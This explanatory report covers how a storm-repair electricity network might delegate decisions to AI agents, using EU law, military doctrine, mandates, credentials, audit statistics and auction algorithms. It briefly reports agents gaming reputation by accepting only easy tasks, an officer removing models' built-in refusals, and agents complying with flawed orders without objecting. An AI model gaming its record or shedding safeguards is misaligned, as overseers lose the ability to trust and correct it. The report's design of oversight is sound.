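- interrupt it so that it comes to a halt in a safe state

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems to match each system's risks, autonomy and context of use. It does not generally require a person to approve each output. The exception is systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, where two competent people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This rule has exemptions, for example in policing and border control.

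Most of these duties fall on the provider. However, *EU AI Act human oversight* notes that Article 26(2) makes the organisation using the system responsible for the overseers' competence, training, authority and support. A control room operator who is assigned to watch an agent but needs a manager's permission to stop it would probably lack the authority the law requires.

None of this applies yet. Article 14 was due to cover the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed it. That regulation came into force six days before the original date, according to *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Lewis Silkin. The new date is 2 December 2027, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*. For AI in products covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I, it is 2 August 2028.

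Annex III includes AI systems used as safety components in running critical infrastructure, and the Florence School of Regulation's *The AI Act in the electricity sector* confirms that this covers electricity. According to the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page, a system that detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions about load distribution, grid stability or shutdown is high-risk. A system that predicts outages and warns the control centre is not, because the operator decides what to do and a false alarm causes no outage.

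It is hard to tell from these examples which systems count as high-risk. Another system, which detects anomalies in grid data for an operator to check, counts as low-risk. *Draft guidelines AI systems*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, explains that a system is high-risk only if it directly protects the infrastructure's physical integrity, which excludes functions that only inform or optimise. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

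The January 2023 version of US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 covers autonomy in weapons. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once someone has activated it, can select and engage targets without further intervention. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not specify what level is appropriate or require a person to approve each shot.

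Much of the human judgement comes before an autonomous weapon is used. Senior officials must review most of these weapons before formal development and again before the forces use them. Some are exempt, such as supervised systems that defend crewed ships and bases against sudden missile attacks, and the Deputy Secretary can waive the reviews when the military need is urgent. An autonomous weapon must also complete its engagement within a time and area that match its commander's intentions. If it cannot, it must stop or ask the operator.

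A control room could limit a switching agent in the same way. An operator might authorise it to restore three named circuits between two and four in the morning, provided every crew on them has signed off. The operator would then make one decision about the limits instead of approving each switching operation. This works only if the conditions the operator checked at two still hold at four.

### Who shares decisions with whom

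In 2010, a NATO research group published a command and control maturity model for groups of organisations that have to act together, such as several armies and relief agencies after a disaster. Each of the model's five levels specifies which decision rights the organisations have given to the group as a whole, who interacts with whom, and who gets which information.

| Level | Decisions held in common | Interaction | Information shared | In the storm |
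|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicted | None | None | None | Each depot ignores the others |
| De-conflicted | Limits that keep members out of each other's way | Very little, about those limits | Where the limits lie | Depots agree who works on which circuit |
| Coordinated | Links between separate plans | Limited, about the linked parts | What the linked parts require | Two depots time their work on a shared circuit |
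| Collaborative | One shared plan | Broad and frequent | Much of what the plan requires | All depots follow a common repair plan and lend crews under it |
| Edge | No fixed allocation; members take on decisions as the situation requires | As much as anyone needs | Everything relevant | Depots regroup crews among themselves as faults appear |

Depots make their own decisions at both the bottom and the top of this table. At the conflicted level they know nothing about each other, while at the edge level they can see what the others are doing and adjust. If a control room gives the depots authority over crew loans but does not show them each other's queues, it has moved towards the conflicted level, even if it intended the opposite.

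In the model, a mature group can work at several levels and recognise which one suits the situation, so the edge level is not always the right choice. After a light storm in one district, de-conflicting may be enough, and time spent on a shared plan would be wasted. The model was not written for mixed networks of people and AI agents, so it does not help decide whether a depot's chief or its agent should make a given choice.

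### Legal force and evidence

| Document | Legal force | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| IMDA's framework | Voluntary | Feedback from more than 60 companies, and case studies |
| Australian Cyber Security Centre and partners | None; security advice | Expert judgement, known kinds of attack and hypothetical scenarios |
| MIT CISR's matrix | None | 30 interviews with 27 executives at nine companies |
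| Article 14 | Binding EU law once it applies | Legislators' judgement |
| US directive | Binding within the Defense Department | The department's policy judgement |
| NATO's model | None | Case studies, and experiments that compared hierarchies with flat groups |

The documents with the most legal force do not have the best evidence. None of the documents compares the results of its way of assigning decisions with the results of another. IMDA's case studies describe what companies did, mostly without error rates, and companies have little reason to publicise their failures. MIT CISR's executives could explain how they divide decisions between people and AI, but not whether a different division would have worked better. The documents are therefore more useful as lists of things to consider than as proof that a particular decision belongs to a person or an agent.

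### The three repair decisions

The next table applies the documents to the storm network. Dayos's tiers have their own row because they are more definite than IMDA's general advice. The US directive has no row because it covers only weapons.

| | Which fault next? | Lend a crew? | Switch the line on? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDA's checkpoints | The agent acts, but unusual choices wait for approval | The agent acts, but unusual or high-stakes loans wait | A person approves |
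| Dayos's tiers | Tier 1: the agent acts, with audits | Tier 2: the agent proposes and a person approves | Tier 3: the agent stays out |
| Australian Cyber Security Centre and partners | The agent may act if errors would do little harm | A person approves if the loan could leave an important site without power | No agent, or at least a person's approval |
| MIT CISR's matrix | Routine, or exploratory if the agent lacks local information | Exploratory, or strategic when crews are very scarce | Consequential: the agent may act within strict limits |
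| Article 14 | Probably not high-risk | Probably not high-risk | Probably high-risk: people must be able to oversee and stop the agent |
| NATO's model | De-conflicted | Collaborative | At least coordinated |

The first four rows all give an agent more freedom over the next fault than over switching. Their agreement is weaker support than it looks, because they all rely on much the same considerations, the harm an error would do and whether anyone can reverse it. If those considerations left something out, all four would be wrong.

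The sources differ on whether an agent may operate the switch at all. MIT CISR's case for automation is that the rule is well defined: the line stays off until every crew has reported "clear". Ordinary software can enforce this by blocking the switch while any report is missing, and IMDA prefers such fixed limits to instructions that an agent might ignore. But the software has only the crews' reports to go on, whereas an operator who hears two crews using "clear" in different senses can stop the switching. Where an error could kill someone, even a weak reviewer is worth the delay, so the control room should require both the software lock and a person's approval.

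The guidance is least consistent on crew loans, because the harm depends on the circumstances. Lending one of four idle crews is minor, but lending the last crew near a hospital may not be. The inventory should list these as two decisions, with the agent free to make the first and a person approving the second. Annex III of the AI Act also covers AI that allocates work according to people's behaviour or personal traits, so an agent that chose which crew to lend based on its members' past speed could count as high-risk even if it never operated a switch.

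For the next fault, the answer depends on who would review the decision. One of Dayos's three questions is whether a person could realistically review each step. A control room reviewing every depot's choices would have less than four minutes for each, while a crew chief reviewing only their own depot's would have 45 minutes. Because the decision passes the test only if the crew chief reviews it, the control room should decide who will review it before scoring it.

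### What one-at-a-time scoring misses

Most of these documents classify one decision, one action or one agent at a time, which can be misleading when decisions interact. Suppose each depot's agent may lend one crew without approval, because anyone can reverse a loan and lose only the time spent on two drives. Five depots each lend a crew to the same badly damaged neighbour, which now has nine crews instead of four. Then the storm turns and all five depots want their crews back. Each loan was low-risk and reversible alone, but reversing them together removes more than half of the neighbour's crews in the middle of its repairs.

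Human approval does not solve this if the approver sees only one side. Suppose depots A and B share a circuit, and each has an operator who approves its switching. A's operator confirms that A's crew has finished and approves switching the line back on. The approval is correct given everything A's operator can see, but it makes the line live while B's crew is still working on it. Under IMDA's checkpoints, this switching would count as a high-stakes action with human approval.

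Several of the documents describe the problem but do not solve it. Version 1.5 of IMDA's framework added a passage on systems with several agents. In one example, a customer service agent offers refunds to settle complaints quickly while another agent blocks them to protect revenue. IMDA recommends testing agents together as well as separately, and it treats a system's complexity as a reason to expect more errors. But rating a whole system as more prone to error does not show an organisation which decisions need a common owner.

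Article 14 of the AI Act requires oversight to address risks from "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which the Act defines to include interaction with other AI systems. The provider of a switching agent would therefore have to consider how its agent might interact with a dispatch agent. But each provider would still consider these interactions only for its own system, and nobody would be in charge of how the systems work together.

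The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners go furthest. They warn that agent systems often consist of tightly coupled parts, and that analysing each part separately is not enough because many of the risks arise between them. They recommend System Theoretic Process Analysis, a method developed at MIT for finding hazards in complex systems. For switching, it would go roughly as follows:

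1. The team names the harm it wants to prevent, here an injury to a crew member from a live line.
2. It draws a diagram of who or what can control the line, and what information each of them receives.
3. For each control action, it asks when taking the action would be dangerous, when failing to take it would be, and what would happen if it came too early, too late or in the wrong order.
4. It works out how a careful person or a properly functioning agent could still end up doing the dangerous thing.

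At step two the diagram would show that A's operator can make the line live but receives no reports from B's crew. The team would find the flaw without assuming that any person or agent had made a mistake. The method takes longer than filling in a score sheet, so it makes sense to use it first for switching, then for crew loans, and perhaps never for choosing the next fault.

The organisation can correct the scores with less work by using the dependency matrix. Where the matrix has a 2, meaning that someone has to make two decisions together, the organisation can score the pair as one decision and give both the stricter tier. A and B's switching would then go to one approver who sees both crews. Where it has a 1, the approval screen can show the result of the linked decision, such as which crews a loan would leave behind. If the organisation gave every linked decision the stricter tier, nearly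 everything would wait for the control room, because the choice of the next fault is also linked to switching.

The total number of crews each depot lends or borrows also needs a limit. The control room could let agents arrange loans freely until a depot has lent two crews or borrowed two, and require a person's approval after that. In the example, a person would have reviewed the neighbour's requests for a third, fourth and fifth crew, and could have asked what would happen if all the lenders wanted their crews back. Two is only a starting guess, and the control room could check it by replaying the last storm's loans under different limits.

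## Granting authority, and widening or withdrawing it

Once an organisation has decided that an agent may make a decision, someone has to grant it that authority in terms that people can check later. These terms are the agent's mandate, which needs to state its purpose, the permitted actions, limits on money and scope, when the agent must stop or ask, an expiry time and the name of an accountable person. A mandate for a depot's dispatch agent might read as follows.

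| Clause | Mandate for the dispatch agent at Depot 7 |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Restore supply in the district safely and quickly: hospitals and care homes first, then the faults that affect most customers |
| Permitted actions | Rank open faults, plan routes and send the depot's four crews to repairs |
| Money | Hire tree-cutting contractors for up to £500 a job and £2,000 a storm |
| Scope | District 7 only; no switching, crew loans or messages to the public |
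| Ask the crew chief | If reports conflict, if a choice passes over a hospital or care home, or if a drive would take over an hour |
| Stop | If the chief or depot manager orders it, or a crew reports danger; send no new instructions, and let crews make their sites safe |
| Expiry | After 48 hours, or when the control room declares the storm over, if that is sooner |
| Accountable person | Helen Marsh, depot manager, who may change or cancel this mandate |

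Stating the purpose helps an agent handle situations that nobody thought to list. The mandate does not mention bridges, but an agent that knows what the repairs are for can work out that a flooded road changes the best order. The purpose needs careful wording, because an agent told to "repair as many faults as possible" would send crews to easy jobs that each serve one house.

The first condition for asking depends on the agent noticing that two reports conflict, but ordinary software can check the other two conditions. The depot manager is the accountable person because she can change the limits.

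### Stating the purpose and leaving the method open

The mandate leaves route planning to the agent. This follows mission command, in which a superior states the intent and the limits and lets the subordinate choose the means. The U.S. Army's manual on mission command, *ADP 6-0* (2019), traces the idea to Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of the Prussian general staff in 1857. Under *Auftragstaktik*, as the Germans called it, a commander gave a subordinate a clear goal, the resources to reach it and a time frame. Moltke believed that commanders who kept intervening did other people's work, made those people less effective and took on more than they could finish.

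Under a similar rule in the American field regulations of 1905, an order should include everything beyond the subordinate's own authority, "but nothing more", and should avoid detailed instructions if the situation may change before the order arrives. By that standard, a control room puts too much in an order if it tells a depot which road to take.

Mission command relies on more than a well-written order. Joint Base Langley-Eustis lists the Army's seven principles as competence, trust, shared understanding, mission orders, commander's intent, disciplined initiative and risk acceptance. Subordinates also need training to make decisions independently, and the Army wants units to practise this in barracks before they depend on it in danger. Subordinates must also be willing to object or change course. *Auftragstaktik* required leaders to act on the situation they saw, even when this went against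 earlier instructions.

People find this hard too. General Stephen Townsend, who led the Army's training and doctrine command, said that "many in our Army find the idea of Mission Command confusing or insincere". Senior leaders blamed years of mandatory training, which had left junior leaders few chances to lead.

### Whether AI agents can work this way

*Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* (Nichols, 2026) argues that the US military should command AI agents as subordinates. Nichols, an Air Force cyber officer, runs dozens of agents on computers in his basement as a hobby. They find and buy underpriced AI hardware, following his intent even when he is unreachable. He wants armed forces to put agents under named commanders and certify them for particular missions. He also wants each unit to run models on machines it controls, because an agent that depends on a supplier's distant servers is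 useless if an enemy or a contract dispute cuts the connection.

His evidence that agents can follow intent is mostly his own experience, and he acknowledges that nobody else audits his agents and that their failures cost only his own money. He proposes a better test, in which about six officers would each command a unit of agents and ten people for a year. They would start with intelligence and cyber operations, use no physical force, and record every order and human intervention.

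We can judge Nichols's case against the requirements of mission command. Agents can be highly competent, but unevenly so. He cites results from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a 30-hour robotics task in all six attempts but failed twice at a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. He concludes that commanders should certify agents task by task. This is sensible because skill at one task is a poor guide to skill at another.

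Shared understanding is harder to establish. Crew chiefs who have worked through several storms together know what a colleague means by "get the hospital back". Twelve copies of one agent will probably interpret that order the same way, but they may all restore power to the main building and not to the pumping station that supplies its water.

The weakest point is agents' willingness to object. Tomašev and colleagues use the term "zone of indifference" for the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without thinking critically. They say that safety training and system instructions set the limits of this zone for current AI systems, and that an agent complies with almost anything inside it. Agents that try to please may also be reluctant to challenge a request. An agent might therefore follow an order to send a crew over a flooded bridge, because the order breaks no safety rule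 that a model's developer would have thought of.

Nichols removes some of his models' built-in refusals because, he says, suppliers add them to limit their own liability or satisfy a government. An agent that no longer refuses forbidden kinds of request could still point out that an order will defeat its own purpose, because these are different abilities. But Nichols admits the removal is imprecise, and he re-evaluates the models afterwards. A depot could test directly whether an agent objects by giving it old cases with a planted contradiction and counting how often it asks before acting.

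The commander remains accountable for what an agent does because, as Nichols accepts, the agent has no career to lose and, in law, no guilty mind. Annett, in an essay for the National Defense University, adds that faster machine decisions do not reduce the obligations of the people in command.

The storm network can therefore adopt part of mission command. The dispatch agent can choose routes and the order of routine repairs, but it should not have a soldier's freedom to set aside earlier instructions when that seems necessary to achieve the purpose. If a limit prevents the agent from achieving the purpose, it should ask Marsh or the chief to change the limit.

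### Passing a task along a chain

A mandate becomes harder to apply when its holder delegates part of the work. *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a proposal by Tomašev and colleagues, covers delegation in which either party can be a person or an AI agent. It considers a task's complexity, criticality, uncertainty, duration, cost, constraints, and resource needs, as well as how much background information it requires, how subjective success is, and how easily people can verify or reverse the result. For instance, a task that needs a lot of private background information should not go to an agent with a short track record.

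They recommend handing over only tasks whose results someone can verify, and splitting any other task until the results of its parts can be verified. This works for choosing a route, because software can check that the route avoids closed roads, but it works badly for lending a crew, because no way of splitting the decision reveals what the crew would have achieved at home.

They also borrow the idea of an authority gradient from aviation, where a large gap in rank or experience between crew members can stop them communicating properly. The senior party may overestimate what the junior one knows and give too little detail, while the junior party may keep quiet about a problem. A control room agent could give too little detail by asking a simple routing agent to "avoid the usual trouble spots".

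Small misunderstandings add up along a chain. Suppose each hand-over preserves 95% of what the original person wanted. An instruction that passes from the company's director to the control room, then to the depot manager, the dispatch agent and finally a routing agent is handed over four times. The routing agent receives 0.95⁴, or 81%, of the original intent. After ten hand-overs, 60% would remain.

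The 95% is an assumption, and real losses probably vary between hand-overs, but the calculation suggests two remedies. Each hand-over could include the director's original wording, so that the routing agent reads it directly instead of a summary of a summary. Each recipient could also repeat the task in its own words before starting, which IMDA recommends for agents. If this check recovered half of what each hand-over loses, 90% would survive all four.

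Tomašev and colleagues set out five choices about how to monitor delegated work.

| Choice | Lighter | More intensive | For the dispatch agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to check | The final result | Each step | Each choice of fault, since restored power does not show whether another fault was more urgent |
| How to observe it | Infer progress from its effects | Ask for updates or receive them live | Both: compare the agent's reports with the trucks' positions |
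| How far to look inside | Inputs and outputs | Reasoning and memory as well | Mainly inputs and outputs, since stated reasoning may not be the real cause |
| How to handle private data | Reveal everything to the person checking | Prove the work is correct without revealing the data | Reveal it, within one company |
| Whom to check | The agent that took the task | Agents further down, through signed reports | Signed reports from any outside routing agent |

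In their proposal, responsibility runs back along the chain. If A delegates to B and B to C, then B must check C's work and answer to A for it. Long chains would also have "liability firebreaks", points where an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down or halt and ask a person for fresh authority. Accepting liability makes sense only if a company stands behind the agent, because the agent has nothing to pay with. In the storm network, the dispatch agent would have to halt and ask for fresh authority.

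Tomašev and colleagues proposed the framework but did not test it in an experiment. Much of it concerns open markets where agents who are strangers to each other bid for work, so a company with twelve depots needs only parts of it.

### Enforcing the limits

Software should enforce as much of the mandate as possible. The basic rule, called least privilege, is that the agent gets only the access its task requires. The Depot 7 agent needs to read fault reports and send instructions to four crews. It should have no connection to the switches, so that it can't operate them by mistake or because an outsider has tricked it.

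Its access should also expire. An agent usually uses a credential, a kind of digital pass, to prove to other software that it has access. If the credential lapses after 48 hours, nobody has to remember to cancel it when the storm is over. For sensitive systems, Tomašev and colleagues would grant access only when a task needs it and end it when the task is done.

IMDA applies similar rules to an agent's authority, which should generally be non-transferable and limited in scope and time. As a rule of thumb, people should not be able to give an agent permissions that they lack themselves. If Marsh may spend £2,000 on contractors, she should not be able to authorise the agent to spend £5,000. IMDA also wants each agent to have its own identity, tied to a responsible person, department or supervising agent. It wants a central register of all agents and their permissions.

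In one of IMDA's case studies, Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data-privacy company, sets such limits on the agent that runs its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director issues a signed credential that specifies which employees' records the agent may use, which expense claims it may accept and the most it may transfer, set at total base salary plus a margin. Secure hardware checks every action against the credential and blocks any that the credential doesn't allow. The agent receives only reference codes in place of salaries and bank details, so nobody can trick it into revealing the real data.

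### Credentials for longer chains

IMDA's rule that authority should not be transferable is hard to apply to long chains of agents. If the dispatch agent starts a routing agent, it cannot pass on its access to the depot's maps. A person could authorise each new agent separately, but one agent may start dozens in a night. IMDA acknowledges that current identity systems do not easily handle agents that start other agents, or agents that serve several people with different permissions.

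Signed delegation credentials are one answer. The dispatch agent keeps its own credential and issues the helper a narrower one, which might only allow it to read the road map of District 7 until four in the morning. If the helper passes work on, it can add restrictions but cannot remove any. If Marsh's mandate allows the agent to issue such credentials, this fits the purpose of IMDA's rule, because no helper can end up with more authority than she had. Tomašev and colleagues would set separate limits on the right to issue them, because an agent that is good at a task may still be bad at judging which other agents to trust with it.

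Narrowing each helper's credential does not limit what the helpers can spend in total. If an agent gives ten helpers a spending limit of £2,000 each, no helper has more authority than the agent, but together they could spend £20,000. To limit the total, they need to draw on one shared budget that the software reduces with every purchase.

*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) develops a credential that ties an agent to a human owner. Before an action goes ahead, software checks that the person owns the agent and has granted this permission, that the permission is currently in effect, and that nobody has revoked it. For example, an owner could let an agent trade up to $50,000 between two dates. The paper proves that an action goes through only if all these checks succeed, assuming that the shared ledger holding the records works correctly. However, an action still stands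 if the ledger finalises it before a revocation, even if the owner sent the revocation first.

The design is for agents on platforms that do not trust each other. A single utility could keep the same records in its own register. Either way, the credential shows who granted the authority, but not whether granting it was wise.

### How a record justifies wider authority

Depot 7's agent is not allowed to arrange crew loans at first. To decide when to allow it, the organisation needs evidence from the agent's record. Suppose auditors check *n* independent decisions and find no harmful errors. If the agent's true rate of harmful errors is *p*, the probability of a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this probability 5%, which is about 3/*n*. With 300 clean decisions, the bound is about 1%, so the record supports, at 95% confidence, a harmful error rate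 below about 1%.

One harmful error raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, or 1.6% for 300 decisions. The organisation must keep that error in the calculation, because if it restarted the count after every error, an agent that was wrong 1% of the time would have about a 40% chance of making 300 correct decisions in a row within its first ten attempts.

The rule also assumes that auditors catch every harmful error. If they catch only 60%, the bound for 300 decisions in which they found no harmful error is 1.7%. Auditors should choose which decisions to check at random, since Tomašev and colleagues warn that agents can build a good reputation by accepting only easy tasks. They should also judge each decision by what the agent could have known. In *Fighting with Data*, a study of AI in military command, Pfaff (2026) points out that a failed plan may have been the best one available, and that a successful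 one may have rested on a coincidence in the data.

Independence is the hardest condition to meet. The twelve depots together make 300 decisions in about 19 hours, but those decisions come from copies of one agent in one storm. Statisticians adjust for such clusters by dividing *n* by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of decisions in each cluster and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. One depot makes 64 decisions in a two-day storm. With clusters of that size, even a correlation of 0.05 reduces 300 decisions to the equivalent of 72, which raises the bound to about 4%.

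### When a clean record is not enough

A clean record is weak evidence that an agent will avoid rare disasters. An agent that wrongly turned on a line once in every thousand switchings would still have a 74% chance of completing 300 without an accident. To support a claim that its error rate was below one in 100,000, it would need 300,000 clean switchings. No utility could wait that long, so the case for automatic switching would have to rest on software locks and hazard analysis instead.

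A record also applies only to conditions like those in which the agent earned it. Pfaff describes an image classifier that seemed good at telling huskies from wolves but was responding to snow in the background. A dispatch agent with a clean record from autumn gales may likewise have relied on a condition that does not hold in an ice storm, such as passable main roads.

When the supplier updates the model, the count of clean decisions should start again, because the new version may be better on average but worse at the depot's particular job. The depot can speed up the new count by running the updated model on past cases before it handles live ones. IMDA includes model updates, changes to tools and shifts in the agent's environment among the triggers for a fresh review.

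The depot first has to know that the model has changed. Ramil and colleagues propose recording a digital fingerprint of the model when its owner registers it, then watching for changes in behaviour such as slower responses or more refusals. They acknowledge that this would miss a replacement model whose behaviour stayed within the normal range. A contract requiring the supplier to announce every update would also help.

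### Widening authority in stages

Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, widened its use of AI coding assistants gradually, according to IMDA. From October 2025 it gave them only to its own staff, only for lower-risk systems, and without connections to outside tools. Meanwhile it built central logging and tested its safeguards with simulated attacks. It then began extending access to other agencies, and planned to include contractors later and add outside tools one at a time.

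The storm network could do the same with its dispatch agents.

| Stage | What the agent may do | What justifies the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rank faults, but show the chief only after the chief has chosen | Its choices are at least as good as the chiefs' |
| 2 | Propose a fault, which the chief approves | 300 audited proposals without a harmful error, from several storms |
| 3 | Send crews to routine faults alone, with random audits | A separate record of proposed loans, which a person still approves |
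| 4 | Arrange loans within the limit on crews lent and borrowed | – |

The Depot 7 mandate belongs to stage 3. The record for choosing faults does not count towards stage 4, because loans depend on different information. Switching has no stage in the table, for the reason given above. The risk tier of a decision still limits how far its agent can advance. Moving up a stage requires Marsh's signature and a new mandate, so that authority does not grow merely because nobody has complained.

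### Withdrawing authority

Taking authority away should be easier than granting it. Any crew chief should be able to stop the agent, but only the accountable person can restore its authority. The organisation should also agree before the storm on what will trigger a withdrawal, because nobody will then be under pressure to keep the agent running.

| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| The agent tries to act outside its mandate | Software cancels its credentials at once, along with any it has issued |
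| A decision causes or nearly causes an injury | All copies of the agent stop until someone finds the cause |
| Auditors find three harmful errors in the last 50 decisions they checked | The agent goes back one stage |
| The model or its tools change | The agent goes back to stage 2 and its record starts again |
| Conditions differ from those in the record | The chief approves each choice until the record covers them |
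| The accountable person leaves and nobody replaces them | The mandate ends |

Bad luck alone would rarely set off the third trigger in any single check. An agent with a true error rate of 1% would make three or more harmful errors in 50 decisions only about 1.4% of the time. Auditors would repeat the check throughout a storm, so some false alarms are likely, but each would take up only some of the chief's time.

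Tomašev and colleagues call automatic cancellation a circuit breaker, and they would apply it to every agent further down a chain of delegation. If the dispatch agent loses its credential, the routing agent it started must lose its own too. They also warn that tasks can pass back and forth between barely qualified agents, and suggest a waiting period before a task changes hands again. A depot could require an agent to work a full shift under the chief's approval before it regains its authority.

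Someone must be ready to take over when the agent stops. The chief needs an up-to-date list of open faults and crew positions that does not depend on the agent. Without one, withdrawing the agent's authority will leave four crews waiting for instructions, and a chief who knows this will hesitate to withdraw it.

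## Coordinating decisions that stay local

Twelve depots can all stay within their mandates and still send three crews to the same fault. When their decisions affect one another, the depots also need a way to coordinate those decisions. The table lists six methods, starting with the one that needs the least communication.

| Method | Messages for one decision among 12 depots | Fits | Cannot handle |
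|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules and territories | None | Work that rarely crosses a boundary | Damage concentrated in one district |
| Exclusive ownership | 3: ask, grant, release | Things only one depot can safely use at a time | Working out who needs them most |
| Shared record of plans | 1 entry, which up to 11 others read | Plans that others can work around | Two depots making the same choice at once |
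| Auction | Up to 24 | Jobs whose cost each bidder can estimate | Jobs that depend heavily on each other |
| Negotiation or voting | 132 each time everyone writes to everyone | Terms that nobody could fix in advance | Urgent decisions |
| Coordinator for exceptions | Those of the local method, plus what the coordinator needs to know | Rare conflicts that the depots cannot settle | Frequent exceptions |

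### Rules, ownership and a shared record

Under a rule such as "Depot 7 repairs everything in District 7", depots do not need to exchange messages during the storm, because the organisation coordinated their work beforehand. But the rule cannot be adjusted to the storm, so Depot 7 may have forty open faults while a neighbouring depot's crews have nothing to do.

Exclusive ownership suits shared equipment and switching. Only the depot that holds the region's mobile crane may use it, and only whoever holds the switching right for a circuit may turn it on. Computer scientists call this kind of exclusive right a lock. Locks can leave depots waiting for each other indefinitely, as when Depot A holds the crane and needs the cable truck, while Depot B holds the truck and needs the crane. The usual remedy is to make everyone claim equipment in the same order. If the crane always comes first, no depot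 can hold the truck while waiting for the crane.

A depot may also lose contact while it holds a lock. A claim on the crane can reasonably lapse after two hours of silence, but a claim on a circuit should never lapse this way, because the silent depot's crew may still be working on the line.

A shared record is a map or list on which each depot posts where its crews are going next. It prevents most duplicated trips, but two chiefs can check it at the same moment, see that no one has claimed a fault and both send a crew. Software can prevent this by refusing the second entry. The fault then goes to whoever posted first, who may not have the nearest crew.

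### The Contract Net protocol

An auction gives a job to whichever bidder seems best placed to do it. Smith (1980), in *The Contract Net Protocol*, set out an early version for networks of sensors and computers. If Depot 4 needs to borrow a crew, it works as follows:

1. **Announce.** Depot 4 tells the others about the job. The announcement briefly describes the work, who may bid, what a bid must contain and when bidding closes.
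2. **Bid.** Each depot compares the job with any others on offer. If it has a suitable crew, it replies with an arrival time and how long the crew can stay.
3. **Award.** Depot 4 chooses a bid and sends the winner the details. It can do this before the deadline if a bid is good enough.
4. **Report.** The crew reports its progress and result to Depot 4, which can end the job early.

This takes 24 messages: eleven announcements, eleven bids, one award and one report. Any depot can announce one job while bidding for another, so the network needs no permanent auctioneer. If a crew's truck breaks down, Depot 4 announces the job again. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the same four steps for agents built on language models. Each agent's bid includes its expected completion time, its confidence and the resources it needs.

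If nobody bids, Depot 4 can ask the others to reply immediately and say whether they are busy, do not qualify, or rank the job too low. If they are busy, it can try again later, but if none of them qualifies, it has to relax its requirements. In a bad storm nearly everyone is busy and repeated announcements clog the radio, so Smith's protocol also lets idle crews advertise themselves to depots that have work waiting.

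Bids are binding in Smith's version, so a depot that bids for two jobs may win both and leave one waiting. Letting winners refuse would avoid this but require more messages. Smith recommends the protocol for work that divides into fairly independent parts, which fits loans better than switching.

### Three crews and three faults

Even an honest, well-run auction can produce a poor plan. Suppose three crews have to reach three faults, with these travel times in minutes:

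| | Fault 1 | Fault 2 | Fault 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crew A | 10 | 12 | 30 |
| Crew B | 11 | 25 | 28 |
| Crew C | 20 | 22 | 24 |

If each crew picks its nearest fault, all three drive to fault 1. An auction that repeatedly awards the lowest remaining bid sends crew A to fault 1, C to fault 2 and B to fault 3, for a total of 60 minutes. The best plan sends A to fault 2, B to fault 1 and C to fault 3, for a total of 47 minutes.

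The auction goes wrong at its first award. A is one minute closer to fault 1 than B is, but A has another fault only two minutes further away, while B's next-best choice is 14 minutes further. A bid of "10 minutes" does not include how much further away the bidder's next-best fault is.

Adjustable prices can coordinate the crews' choices. *New Auction Algorithms for the Assignment Problem and Extensions* (Bertsekas, 2023) describes a method that Bertsekas first proposed in 1979. Applied to the crews, it gives each fault a price in minutes, starting at zero. A crew without an assigned fault adds each fault's price to its travel time there and bids for the fault with the lowest sum. It raises that fault's price by the difference between its lowest and second-lowest sums, plus a small fixed increment, here a quarter of a minute. If another crew held the fault, that crew loses it and has to bid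 again.

| Bid | Crew | Travel time plus price for faults 1, 2 and 3 | Takes | New price | Who loses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 10, 12, 30 | Fault 1 | 2.25 | – |
| 2 | B | 13.25, 25, 28 | Fault 1 | 14.25 | A |
| 3 | C | 34.25, 22, 24 | Fault 2 | 2.25 | – |
| 4 | A | 24.25, 14.25, 30 | Fault 2 | 12.5 | C |
| 5 | C | 34.25, 34.5, 24 | Fault 3 | 10.5 | – |

After five bids the crews have reached the best plan. B's bid raised the price of fault 1 enough that A did better to choose a different fault. No money changes hands, and the crews can then discard the prices or use them to start the next round of faults.

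Bertsekas shows that the final total exceeds the best possible total by at most the number of crews times the increment. Here that is 0.75 minutes, and since all the travel times are whole minutes, the plan must be the best possible. Without the increment, crews that like two faults equally could keep taking them from each other for ever.

A small increment can make the auction slow. Suppose three crews are all five minutes from two faults and 65 minutes from the third. They outbid each other for the two near faults in half-minute steps, and make about 240 bids before one of them accepts the long drive. Bertsekas calls this a price war. It is shorter if the auction runs first with a large increment and then again with a smaller one, starting from the prices reached in the first run.

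### Bidding for several jobs at once

Crews usually plan several repairs ahead, and the cost of one job depends on which others are on the list. Choi, Brunet and How (2009), in *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation*, developed the consensus-based bundle algorithm for this problem in fleets of autonomous vehicles. A bundle is one bidder's list of jobs. In the storm, software would run the algorithm for each crew:

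1. **Build a list.** The crew's software adds the job that improves its route most, then the next best, until the list is full. It may add a job only if its bid beats the highest bid it knows of.
2. **Exchange bids.** It sends nearby crews a table with the highest known bid for each job, who made it and how recent the information is.
3. **Resolve conflicts.** The higher bid wins, and a fixed rule breaks ties. A crew that loses a job also drops every job it added after that one, because it had worked out their value on the assumption that it would do the lost job too.
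4. **Repeat.** The crews rebuild their lists and exchange bids again until the tables stop changing.

The algorithm needs no auctioneer, and crews that cannot reach each other directly can pass bids through other crews. According to *Consensus Based Task Allocation for Angles-Only Local Catalog Maintenance of Satellite Systems* (2026), the algorithm still produces a solution when the bidders have different information about the situation.

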